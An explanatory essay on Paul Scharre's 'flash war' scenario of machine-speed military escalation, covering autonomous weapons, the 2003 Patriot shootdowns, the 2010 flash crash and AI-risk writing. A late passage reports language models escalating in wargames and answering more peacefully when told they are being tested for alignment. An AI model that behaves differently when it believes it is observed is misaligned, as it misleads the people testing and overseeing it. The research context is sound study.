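# Flash war: Paul Scharre's scenario of machine-speed escalation and its use in AI risk writing

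## Scharre's scenario and the accidents behind it

A flash war is an armed conflict that interacting automated systems start or escalate before people can intervene. The name is modelled on the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within half an hour, in part because algorithms were trading with one another faster than people could follow. The idea is hypothetical, and the case for taking it seriously rests on accidents with existing weapons, near misses in past crises, and the comparison to markets.

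Paul Scharre gives the best-known account of a flash war in *Army of None* (2018). Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who served in Iraq and Afghanistan, led the Pentagon team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons. He then moved to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington.

In Scharre's scenario, a machine fires when its owners would not have wanted it to, the other side's machines fire back, the exchange spreads, and nobody stops it in time. The evidence for these steps is uneven. Weapons already in service have fired on the wrong targets while people were nominally in charge of them, but no enemy machine fired back in any of the accidents Scharre describes.

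### Three kinds of human control

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human decision once it is activated. People set the targeting criteria in advance, but nobody picks the particular tank or radar that the weapon hits.

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report for CNAS, distinguishes three degrees of human control over a machine. With a human in the loop, the machine performs a task and then waits for approval before continuing. With a human on the loop, it continues unless a supervisor halts it. With the human out of the loop, nobody can watch the machine and correct it in time. These categories do not depend on how intelligent the machine is, so even a household thermostat runs with the human out of the loop whenever its owner is away.

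At least 30 countries have air and missile defences with an on-the-loop mode, because a salvo of incoming missiles can arrive faster than a crew can approve each shot. Experts disagree about whether this counts as human control. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) classes a supervised weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision is too limited to make a difference. Scharre distinguishes supervised weapons from fully autonomous ones but largely accepts that supervision can be ineffective. He gives the example of a self-driving car at motorway speed in dense traffic, where a steering wheel does the passenger little good, especially if the passenger was not paying attention.

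### The scenario in *Army of None*

Scharre sets out the scenario in chapter 13 of the book, under the heading "War at Machine Speed". It begins during a period of tension between states that are not yet fighting. American forces routinely maneuver for position against Russian aircraft over the Black Sea, Iranian fast boats in the Strait of Hormuz and Chinese ships in the South China Sea. A small incident in such places can escalate.

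Drones had already complicated these encounters by the time Scharre wrote. In 2013 China flew one over the Senkaku Islands, which both China and Japan claim. Japan sent up an F-15 fighter, and the drone eventually turned back. Japan then announced that it would shoot down drones entering its territory, a harsher rule than the one it applied to piloted aircraft. China answered that it would treat such a shootdown as an act of war and strike back. People would have had to carry out these threats, but if each side had written its rule into software, the shootdown and the counterstrike would need no further human decision.

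Scharre thinks governments can cope with this kind of friction as long as the machines do what their owners intend, but operators have lost control of drones before. In 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout helicopter drone wandered 23 miles off course towards the restricted airspace around Washington. In 2017 an Army Shadow drone flew more than 600 miles after its operators lost contact, and crashed in a Colorado forest. Neither did much harm. An armed machine is more dangerous because, even with instructions to fire only in self-defence, it may fire in circumstances its owners did not foresee. If it kills another country's soldiers or civilians, both governments will find it hard to back down.

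Scharre's account of how a single malfunction of that sort could lead to war comes from his interview for the book with Heather Roff, then a research scientist at Arizona State University. Roff was less worried about an isolated platform than about networks of systems working together. In Roff's example, India and Pakistan each have an autonomous system patrolling their border, linked to other systems and permitted to escalate in self-defence. One engagement can then set off responses well beyond the two machines that began it, and Roff warned that this "could escalate very quickly". In the chapter, Scharre does not specify which weapons would fire next or why the fighting would spread beyond the border.

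Scharre also reports contrary evidence, noting that states shoot down one another's drones fairly often. Pakistan destroyed what it said was an Indian drone over Kashmir, Syria shot down an American one in 2015, and Turkey shot down a drone, presumably Russian, that had crossed from Syria. None of these incidents led to wider conflict. Scharre suggests this may be because sovereignty was not in dispute, so other governments regarded shooting down a drone that had entered another country's airspace as reasonable. Over the disputed Senkakus, a government that lost a drone might feel it had to escalate to uphold its claim. This explanation is plausible but has little support, and the Kashmir case fits it badly, since India claims the part of Kashmir that Pakistan controls.

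Another episode shows how de-escalation can depend on somebody being free to back down. In December 2016 China seized a small American underwater drone in the South China Sea. In a 2018 talk at the Carnegie Council, a New York forum on international affairs, Scharre recalled that China blamed someone junior for acting without authorisation and returned the drone. He then asked what the Sea Hunter, a US Navy ship that can sail without a crew, should do if an enemy jammed its communications and tried to board it. The Navy could let the enemy take a $20 million ship or give the ship authority to defend itself. If a ship with that authority had been involved in 2016, the seizure would have been much harder to explain away.

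The phrase "flash war" is older than the book. It had appeared by April 2015 in Defense One's *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* (2015), by Alexander Velez-Green, a research intern in the CNAS initiative on future warfare that Scharre was directing by early 2016. The essay draws on the flash crash and a Soviet false alarm of 1983, as Scharre does, but its main example is a cyber conflict. Country A breaks into country B's networks to steal information, B's automatic defences trace the intrusion and attack A's systems, and A's defences counterattack. Operators who noticed could order their own side to stop, but whichever side stopped first would be exposed.

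Other writers had reached the same idea without the name. In a 2016 guest essay for IEEE Spectrum, *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?*, Mark Gubrud warned that networks of autonomous weapons could start a war by accident and then escalate it out of control. He traced the worry to 1988, when a US Navy air defence system shot down an Iranian airliner. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* cites trading algorithms as a warning of what two adversaries' autonomous systems might do to each other. Scharre added a detailed argument, much of it worked out in the 2016 report, about why a machine's mistake could do more damage than a person's.

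### Damage potential

Scharre allows that an autonomous weapon might fire on the wrong targets less often than soldiers do. His argument in the 2016 report is mainly about the consequences of such errors. He starts from a term in Pentagon policy, the unintended engagement, which means an attack on something that the human operators did not mean to attack. He then asks how much harm a weapon that starts making such attacks could do before a person corrects it, and he calls this the weapon's damage potential.

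The damage an autonomous weapon could do if it fails depends partly on the hazard of its task, which varies with the warhead and the surroundings. A weapon carrying 2,000-pound bombs is more hazardous than one carrying a taser. The potential damage also rises with the speed at which the weapon engages targets, the amount of ammunition it carries, its geographic reach, and the delay between the first failure and its correction. Human control matters because it determines that delay. A person who must approve each shot cannot always prevent the first bad one, but can withhold approval for the second.

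The American HARM missile and the Israeli Harpy, a small expendable drone, illustrate the point. Both home in on enemy radars. HARM flies for about four and a half minutes, so a crew has to aim it at a known or likely radar. The Harpy can circle for more than two and a half hours and search a wide area, so its operators need only believe that there are radars somewhere in that area. If both carried the same faulty seeker, which mistook friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars, HARM would attack such an object only if it happened to lie in front of the missile during its short flight. The Harpy would have hours to come across one, and its operators might have no way to call it back.

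Each of these weapons destroys itself when it attacks, so it can destroy only one wrong target. Scharre therefore adds a hypothetical third weapon, a fully autonomous drone that hunts radars, carries several missiles and returns to base. It might stay aloft for 8 to 24 hours, and a faulty one could keep attacking until it ran out of ammunition.

The report comes closest to the later scenario when it discusses reusable drones. A Harpy does not return, so nobody sends one on patrol, and launching one means deciding to attack. A reusable drone can patrol before any fighting has begun, and a government that sends a fully autonomous one into a disputed area may be letting it decide whether to start hostilities as well as which targets to attack. At the Carnegie Council, Scharre used the same distinction to explain why such weapons were rare. In the 1980s the US Navy had a version of the Tomahawk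 missile that could search for Soviet ships over the horizon. The Navy retired it in the 1990s, and people familiar with it told Scharre that commanders saw little sense in firing a scarce missile without knowing where the ships were. That objection does not apply to a drone that can return if it finds no target.

The potential damage grows when a military fields many copies of one system. Identical machines share their software, so a flaw in one, or an opening for hackers, is probably present in the whole fleet. Thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake at once, because people err in different ways. For a military, the most immediate danger is mass fratricide, meaning attacks by its own weapons on its own or allied forces. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, observe that this danger gives armed forces a selfish reason to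 keep people in the chain of decision. They also argue that the same loss of control threatens stability between states, since it could turn a crisis into a war.

Better testing would make failures less frequent, but Scharre argues that it could not eliminate them. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who used the term "normal accident" for a failure that is rare but, over a long enough time, inevitable in a complex system whose parts affect one another quickly. The standard example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where a leaking seal, a closed valve, a second valve stuck open and two misleading indicators combined within 13 seconds. The operators were able to intervene but did not understand what was happening. They took eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the open one. The time to correction,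 which affects a system's damage potential, therefore includes the time people need to work out what has gone wrong.

A commander might accept a weapon with a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting friendly forces in any one encounter, but over a million encounters that rate produces about 100 fratricides.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The main military evidence in the 2016 report comes from Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives a fuller account of what led to the accidents. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the system since the late 1970s and, after the accidents, led the Army's effort to make Patriot operators more vigilant.

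Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each engagement, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower down, where the traffic is denser and a radar track is easier to misread. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised leaving the automatic mode off. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's ballistic missiles came in too fast for the semi-automatic mode, so the Army switched the automatic mode on. Its apparent success led to a trust in the automatic mode that Hawley considered unwarranted.

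The first aircraft was a British Tornado, which a Patriot battery destroyed in March 2003, killing the crew. Scharre counts three failures, and the aircraft would have survived if any one of them had not occurred. The system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars and would have been a legitimate target. The electronic identification that should have marked the aircraft as friendly did not work, a problem seen many times in exercises. Finally, the operator, whose approval the system needed, accepted the classification and authorised the shot. Army researchers attributed this last failure to automation bias, an uncritical trust in the machine that in effect lets it decide while a person is nominally in control.

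Commanders responded by ordering the launchers into standby, so that no battery could fire until someone had taken a second look. That precaution played a part in the next accident, on 2 April, when a Patriot unit reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Electromagnetic interference between radars probably produced the false track. According to Hawley, the officer directing the battalion ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. The officer did not know or, under pressure, forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, and the first launcher to come out of standby fired. The interceptor killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18, which its seeker had probably detected after switching on near the place where the missile should have been.

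The two fratricides made up 18 per cent of Patriot's 11 engagements in the campaign, a rate that Army investigators called unacceptable. But they were very few relative to the number of chances for error. The Army had 60 batteries in the field and coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so a Pentagon advisory board estimated that Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Scharre takes the two figures together to describe a normal accident, a failure too improbable to show up reliably in testing but close to certain over a whole war.

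The shootdowns show that a weapon can attack the wrong target with a human in the loop. They also make the kinds of control harder to tell apart. Hawley concluded that an automated system with a badly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", and doubted that any training would make people reliable supervisors, because the job requires staying vigilant through long stretches when nothing happens. Scharre is less pessimistic, stressing that people recognised each error afterwards and stopped it from spreading. Both readings fit the facts. After the second shootdown the Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and Patriot did not fire again in the campaign. This did little harm only because, as Hawley points out, Iraq happened to launch no more ballistic missiles.

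The Patriot record provides evidence only about the first shot of a flash war, not the escalation that would follow. The victims were allies, whose governments had every reason to treat the deaths as accidents, and there was no hostile system to return fire. The closest case to return fire came a day after the loss of the Tornado, when a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16 and the pilot fired on the radar and destroyed it, without killing anyone. The incident shows how readily a mistaken signal can draw fire. But a person made the decision to shoot, and the radar belonged to his own side, so it doesn't show what two hostile automated networks would do.

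### Judgment in a crisis

Scharre contrasts the Patriot crews with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty at an early-warning centre near Moscow on the night of 26 September 1983. A new satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, then four more. Soviet doctrine required Petrov to report an attack, but he correctly reported a malfunction. The satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as missile launches.

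Petrov doubted the alarm for reasons that the warning system had no way to use. In Scharre's account on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Petrov distrusted the satellites because they had only recently entered service, and he saw no sense in an American first strike with only five missiles. He also called the ground radar operators, who saw nothing. Even so, he later put the odds that the attack was real at about even. Scharre says an automatic system in Petrov's place would have done whatever its programmers had told it to do.

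It is less certain that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. Scharre grants that nobody knows what Petrov's superiors would have done with a report of an attack, and other people would still have had to decide before any launch. Petrov's warning system and the Patriot both raised a false alarm with a person in the loop. Petrov doubted the alarm and had some minutes to check it against other evidence, while the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado belonged to a community that Army investigators criticised for "trusting the system without question".

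In chapter 18 of *Army of None*, Scharre also argues that even if every weapon worked perfectly, leaders could not program their future judgment. His example is the American U-2 reconnaissance aircraft shot down over Cuba on 27 October 1962, at the height of the missile crisis. Robert McNamara, then secretary of defense, later recalled that President Kennedy's advisers had agreed in advance to treat such a shootdown as a deliberate Soviet escalation and attack without meeting again. When the news came, they reconsidered, thought it might have been an accident, and held off.

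David Danks, a philosopher and psychologist then at Carnegie Mellon University, told Scharre that the change of mind was a case of projection bias, the tendency to assume that one's future self will want what one wants now. People predict their own preferences fairly well in familiar situations but badly in new ones. A weapon that followed its instructions perfectly would still be acting on what people wanted when they wrote them. Human subordinates can follow vaguer orders. On 80,000 Hours, Scharre gave the example of telling soldiers that they may defend themselves but must not start a war, which is imprecise but which most of them will understand.

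The U-2 incident also supplies an argument for automation, which Scharre acknowledges in general terms. Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev had ordered that nobody fire on American reconnaissance aircraft, but somebody fired anyway. An autonomous battery programmed with Khrushchev's order would have let the aircraft pass, but an autonomous American force programmed with the advisers' agreement would have attacked Cuba once the aircraft was lost.

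## How fast exchanges between machines could escalate

Scharre looks to financial markets for evidence of how an exchange between machines might escalate. Competing firms run programs that trade with one another in millionths of a second, too fast for anyone to approve each trade. Those programs took part in the flash crash of 6 May 2010, which investigators reconstructed almost second by second from trading records.

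### The flash crash, step by step

Investors were already nervous that day about government debt in Europe. Prices were moving sharply and fewer orders than usual were waiting to be filled. At 2.32 p.m. a mutual fund company, which Scharre names as Waddell & Reed of Kansas, began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large American companies, in effect a bet on where the index will stand on a set date. The company already owned shares, and selling the futures would protect it if share prices fell.

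Offering so many contracts at once would have pushed the price down, so the company used a program that sold them in pieces. According to a joint report that September by two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the program was designed to sell at 9 per cent of the volume traded over the previous minute, with no limit on price or time. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the regulators' account and adds its own analysis.

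Trading volume turned out to be a poor guide to how much the market could absorb. High-frequency traders, firms that may hold a contract for only seconds, bought many of the futures and quickly resold them, often to one another. Every resale counted as volume, so the program sold faster, which could lead to still more resales. For every 100 contracts traded, the program sold nine more. If each of those nine then changed hands 12 times, the resales alone would produce 108 contracts of volume, and the next sale would be larger than the last. This example is simplified because the real market had many other buyers and sellers, but fast traders did resell contracts very quickly. According to Scharre, they exchanged 27,000 contracts in one 14-second period, more than a third of the number the company wanted to sell.

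By 2:45:28, the remaining orders to buy E-minis covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) then stopped trading in E-minis for five seconds. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders during the pause, and the market reopened with an auction, as it does every morning. Prices steadied, and the E-mini, which had fallen 5.1 per cent in 13 minutes, rose 6.4 per cent in the next 23.

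The trouble lasted longer in individual shares, where many small investors had left standing orders to sell if the price dropped. Between 2.40 and 3.00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 per cent above or below their 2.40 levels. Some shares sold for a penny. The exchanges and the industry's own regulator cancelled the clearly erroneous trades after the market closed.

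### Disputed causes

Scharre calls the sell program the spark that lit the fire, but the official figures only partly support this. The program had sold about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts when prices hit their low. If the whole sale took about 20 minutes, as he reports, it sold the remaining 40,000 or so in the next few minutes, while prices were rising. Heavy selling did not bring the market down again once buyers had returned.

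CME also thought that the regulators had overstated the importance of this one sale. In a reply quoted by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), the exchange said that the 75,000 contracts made up 1.3 per cent of the day's volume and less than 9 per cent of the volume during the sale. It called the orders a legitimate hedge and said that the mood of the market was evident well before they arrived. CME had an interest in the matter, since the crash began on its trading platform.

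The role of the fast traders is clearer. Kirilenko and colleagues had records that identified every account trading E-minis on 6 May and the three days before. They concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last contracts available at each price before slower traders could reach them. In the later journal version, they reported that the fast traders' trading pattern did not change when prices fell. These firms and the slower middlemen never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. The regulators had drawn on an early draft of this work, so it does not independently confirm the official account.

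Navinder Singh Sarao, a London trader, was also manipulating the market on the day of the crash. He used a program to spoof the E-mini, placing large orders and cancelling them before anyone could accept, so that other traders would misjudge demand. In 2016 he pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing. Scharre thinks the spoofing may have made the market less stable but that it would be too simple to blame Sarao for the crash. The program was reportedly off during the steepest part of the fall, and Sarao went on manipulating the market for another five years.

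The most troubling part of the flash crash, as a precedent for flash war, is that it required no malfunction. The sell program followed its instructions, and the fast traders traded as usual. Scharre's military scenario starts with a weapon that malfunctions, but the crash suggests that two sets of working machines could be enough, perhaps with a third party feeding them false signals. In the market, a five-second pause was enough to bring buyers back, and officials could cancel the worst trades. A similar recovery would be much harder in war, because losses such as a sunk ship can't be reversed.

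### Two pricing programs

Scharre's other, much simpler example involves two booksellers on Amazon. Michael Eisen, a biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, noticed that both were asking millions of dollars for *The Making of a Fly*, an ordinary book on genetics. Once a day, the first seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the second's, to undercut it slightly. A few hours later, the second seller's program set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Eisen guessed that the second seller did not own a copy and wanted a margin large enough to buy one if an order came in.

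Each rule made commercial sense, but together they multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, in every round, so it grew exponentially. Starting from $100, it would take about 52 rounds to reach $23 million. The price peaked at $23,698,655.93, plus $3.99 for shipping, before somebody noticed and it dropped to $134.97.

The price in such an exchange keeps rising only if the product of the two multipliers is greater than one. If the second seller had used a multiplier below about 1.0017, the product would have been less than one and the price would have gradually fallen. Neither seller could have found the fault by testing one program alone.

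The price war also did not depend on speed. At one round a day, 52 rounds take more than seven weeks, and either bookseller could have checked the price and stopped it at any time.

### Missiles and milliseconds

Bradford Tousley, who directed the Tactical Technology Office at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, told Scharre that automated trading was a "great analogy" for the problems of military automation. But he was not worried about a flash war, because weapons take time to reach their targets. A hypersonic missile, he said, might take 20 minutes to travel 700 miles. He made an exception for cyberspace and electronic warfare (jamming and deceiving radars and radios), where a bad event can happen in milliseconds.

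At a millisecond a round, the 52 rounds in the bookselling example would take about 0.05 seconds. At 20 minutes a round, they would take about 17 hours, long enough for two governments to hold several meetings and telephone each other.

But a war might not need 52 rounds. Suppose each side's machines answer an attack with twice as many missiles as they just received. If the first attack is one missile, the fifth reply is a salvo of 32. At 20 minutes a round, that salvo leaves 100 minutes after the first launch, and the two sides have by then fired 63 missiles. If each reply is instead four-fifths the size of the attack before it, the tenth reply is about a tenth the size of the first attack, and the total never exceeds five times the first attack. In this sketch, the size of each reply relative to the attack before it therefore matters more than the speed. The sketch ignores that some targets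 matter more than others. One missile that sinks a crowded warship may do more to start a war than 30 that fall in the sea.

In the drone shootdowns that Scharre lists, none of which led to wider conflict, the reply seems to have been weaker than the provocation. But people chose those replies, and they could judge what the other side would tolerate. With programmed replies, each side would have to decide beforehand how strongly to respond, without knowing how strong the other's replies would be relative to a provocation.

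Tousley's figure of 20 minutes is also for long range. Ships and aircraft maneuvering around each other in the Black Sea or the Strait of Hormuz are far closer than 700 miles, so a missile would arrive much sooner. Even when there is time to intervene, people need a way to stop the machines. In the summer of 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital switched on a new system that failed to register its own completed trades and kept repeating them, at more than a thousand a second. The problem was obvious at once, but the firm had built no way to switch the system off, and its engineers took 45 minutes to halt it. By then, according to Scharre, Knight had lost $460 million, more than its $365 million in assets.

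Tousley's exception for cyberspace holds for individual actions. In DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, programs competed to find software flaws and patch or exploit them without human help. But a campaign of cyberattacks can move slowly. The 2007 attacks on Estonia lasted two weeks, even though hijacked computers sent Estonian websites four million requests a second at the peak. Milliseconds would probably matter in a shooting war only if a cyberattack set off physical weapons, for instance by blinding a radar whose loss the defender's machines treat as the start of an attack. The missiles launched in response would still take minutes to arrive, though it might be impossible to recall them.

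Altmann and Sauer expect competition to push militaries into giving their machines such permissions. Drawing on the Cold War and the use of remotely piloted drones, they argue that autonomous weapons will spread easily and set off an arms race, making crises less stable and escalation more likely. The Arms Control Association article adds that no military could train for, test or foresee the rapid sequence of events when two adversaries' systems meet. This problem is worse for armed forces than for the booksellers, who could have seen each other's prices every day, because armed forces keep their software secret. Neither argument is based on observing two hostile systems interact, so both give reasons to expect escalation but don't show how often it would happen.

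### Wargames and simulated crises

Scharre watched an exercise over California in which researchers from the Naval Postgraduate School flew ten drones against ten others, with simulated shooting. The human commanders chose a behaviour for their swarms and clicked a button, and the swarms met within seconds. One round ended in a 3–3 draw, and the evenly matched aircraft sometimes circled without either side gaining an advantage. The exercise tested combat at machine speed but could not test escalation, because the drones could not call in reinforcements or start a wider war.

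RAND, a non-profit research institute, examined the question more directly in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues. In their wargame, human players commanded forces that included autonomous systems and chose how much autonomy to allow them. Players changed these settings to signal resolve. The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, meaning escalation that neither side's leaders intended. The study also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that an adversary wants to de-escalate. This is the most direct support for Scharre's scenario from any of these experiments, but it comes from one exploratory game. It shows that experienced people can escalate into such a war in a simulation, but provides little evidence of how likely one is in reality.

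Later experiments replaced the human players with language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. None of them tested speed, because the models take turns and the game waits for their answers. Rivera and colleagues (2024) used five models that are now long out of date, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, as decision-makers for imaginary nations, with options from trade agreements to nuclear attack. Another model worked out the consequences. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five models escalated at first, and although peaceful actions were more common overall, most models occasionally produced a violent or nuclear one.

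In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London built a more elaborate game, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises, 329 turns in all. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent, even when it was losing.

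Two features of the design bear on a flash war. The first is a rule for accidents, under which the game occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only the side responsible knew that it was a mistake. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games. The models reached all-out nuclear war three times, and in two of those cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser action that the accident rule escalated to all-out war. Its choices, a final nuclear warning and an expanded nuclear campaign, were already extreme, so the accidents completed an escalation that was well under way.

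The other feature is the deadline in 12 of the games, a turn after which the game ended. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The deadline meant certain defeat for a losing model but did not reduce its time to think, so the result is not evidence about time pressure. The deadline games also used different crisis scenarios, and Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the two effects. Over the tournament the models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning, more than 2,000 a turn, whereas an air defence battery reacts automatically.

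The pairing made a large difference, as it did with the pricing programs. In a crisis over an alliance, Claude and Gemini escalated to threatening strategic nuclear attack within 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same crisis for 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling, such as putting forces on alert.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found that models threatened or used nuclear weapons far less often. It gave eight models 151 scenarios written by specialists, varying the country and the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Actual use was rare, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate at 1.9 per cent.

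Repetition explains part of the gap between 1.9 and 95 per cent. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns with two decisions in each. If the decisions were independent, a 1.9 per cent chance at each would give roughly a 45 per cent chance of at least one nuclear strike per game. The rest of the gap presumably comes from differences between the models and from Payne's rules, which set them against an opponent in a contest that somebody had to win. Jensen and colleagues asked single multiple-choice questions, so no reply could provoke another. They also found that a model asked the same escalation question five times, with the options in a new order each time, gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases.

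Small changes in the prompt can also affect how readily a model escalates. Payne ran all his games in English, and *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026), Chupilkin asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average fell from 20.7 to 7.3 when he added one sentence telling the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values, and every model's average went down. A military that tested such a model before connecting it to its forces could therefore get more peaceful answers than the model would give in a crisis.

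## How AI risk writing uses the scenario, and the objections

Writers on catastrophic AI risk have taken up the flash war as one way that AI could kill vast numbers of people, though nobody knows how often opposing machines would escalate a real crisis. These writers go further than Scharre by explaining why governments might automate retaliation despite knowing the danger, and their scenarios end in devastation or even extinction.

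### A race to automate

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, presents the flash war as a result of competition between states. The paper argues that AI can sort through the large volume of information from modern sensors faster than a human staff, so a military that uses AI can act sooner, and its rivals need AI to keep up. Eventually, people may be unable to follow the fighting well enough to direct it. *A Stable Nuclear Future*, by Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), reports that some Chinese scholars expect the same thing and call it a "battlefield singularity".

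The next step is automatic retaliation. In 2014 a leak revealed that the US National Security Agency was developing MonsterMind, a system meant to detect and block cyberattacks without human help. Some suggested it might one day strike back as well. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if several countries adopted automatic retaliation, a false alarm could turn into a full-scale war before anyone intervened. They cite the flash crash and Petrov's false alarm, which they think an AI in his place might have treated as real.

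Leaders could foresee these dangers and still automate. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that leaders who regard a war as a fight for survival may rationally accept a 10 per cent chance of losing control of more autonomous weapons, with catastrophic results, if they believe that holding back would mean a 99 per cent chance of defeat. If their rivals reason the same way, nobody gains much of an advantage and everyone is in more danger. The percentages are illustrative, and the argument depends heavily on the second one. If holding back raised the chance of defeat by only a few points, or if the country could survive a defeat, the risk would be much harder to justify.

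The short story "Automated Warfare" combines these steps. Militaries first ask AI systems for advice, then give them more influence after finding that the systems make better decisions than people. A new technology makes attacks faster and harder to detect. Commanders fear a surprise attack that would cripple their forces before they could respond, so they reluctantly let machines retaliate. They would prefer every country to automate less, but they don't trust their rivals to hold back. Eventually, a system mistakenly detects an attack and launches a counterattack. The other side's machines respond, and the war ends before anyone understands how it started.

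Most of the remedies target the race. Hendrycks and colleagues want humans to make any decision to launch a nuclear weapon and to check other irreversible decisions. They recommend using AI to strengthen cyberdefence so that fewer attacks succeed. They also recommend international agreements with verification and enforcement, so that a cautious country need not fear that others will undercut it. Their broader proposals include safety regulation, documentation of the data used to train AI, and perhaps public control of general-purpose AI through a joint project like CERN, the European physics laboratory. The agreements probably matter most for preventing a flash war, since the militaries in the story insist on human control for years and give it up only because they expect their rivals to do so.

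### Changes from Scharre's version

The war in the story starts when a warning system mistakenly reports an attack, and the first shot is already a major counterattack. In Scharre's scenario, the fighting starts with an error by one armed machine on patrol and has to grow from there. The story's rapid escalation is easier to believe, but it requires far more automation than Scharre's autonomous patrols in a few tense places, because two countries must have automated most of their chains of command.

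Hendrycks and colleagues also leave out several of Scharre's doubts. They do not discuss the drone shootdowns that led to no wider conflict, or Tousley's objection that missiles take minutes to arrive. Their story avoids that objection by inventing an unspecified faster weapon. They write that the Soviets would probably have launched a nuclear counterstrike if Petrov had passed on the warning, whereas Scharre leaves the outcome open. They mention that the market recovered quickly from the flash crash, but not that an automatic five-second pause came just before the recovery.

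These omissions partly reflect the work's purpose, which was to explore what could go wrong, for a wide audience. The work acknowledges that some of its scenarios are more likely than others. It does keep Perrow's idea of the normal accident, in a separate chapter on organisations, and concludes from it that the priority should be to stop accidents from cascading into catastrophes.

### Whether militaries would give up control

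*AI and Autonomy in War* (Lewis, 2018), a report for the American research organisation CNA, argues that common fears about military AI overlook how armed forces use weapons. Before anyone fires, a commander has set the goals of the operation, planners have chosen targets and forces, and rules of engagement have limited when troops may shoot. Earlier still, the military has tested the weapon, reviewed its legality and trained people to use it. Lewis regards all this as human control and concludes that no soldier or weapon is truly autonomous.

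The main example comes from Afghanistan, where civilian deaths were undermining the international force's mission. Its commander, General Stanley McChrystal, changed how the force planned operations. Placing snipers in key positions beforehand, for instance, reduced the need for artillery and air strikes. The force then caused fewer civilian casualties, which Lewis attributes largely to soldiers having fewer decisions to make under pressure. A military could manage a risky AI system in the same way, by restricting beforehand where and how it operates.

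This is a good answer to the idea that a government would switch on a machine and let it fight, but it is weaker against a flash war because each military plans only for its own side. Both could obey their rules of engagement and still provoke each other, much as the two booksellers' programs each followed a sensible rule. Lewis partly concedes this, noting that people often correct misunderstandings by talking to one another over time and that a system working out of contact gives them fewer chances to do so. The report's list of resulting risks includes inadvertent actions that lead to escalation between states.

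Lewis also dismisses apocalyptic fears because they assume general AI, meaning AI that can reason about many kinds of problem, which he considers a distant prospect, if it is possible at all. That argument is weaker now. In 2018 a program that could beat the world's best Go players had to learn the game again from scratch if the size of the board changed, whereas today's leading models can write software, prove theorems and play out a nuclear crisis. A flash war would not need general AI anyway. The trading programs of 2010 were much simpler than today's models, and they still contributed to a crash that no one had planned.

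### Misaligned goals or misplaced trust

AI researchers call a system aligned if it tries to do what its owners want. Much of the writing on AI catastrophe is about misaligned systems, which pursue some other goal. This raises the question of whether a flash war would require a misaligned system.

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, describe a war in which the machines follow their owners' programming. Fleets of tens of millions of drones guard disputed borders. Leaders who want to look tough in negotiations program "red lines" into the fleets, which attack automatically whenever the other side crosses one. Because the counterattacks are excessive, each one crosses another line, and the fighting spreads until almost everyone is dead.

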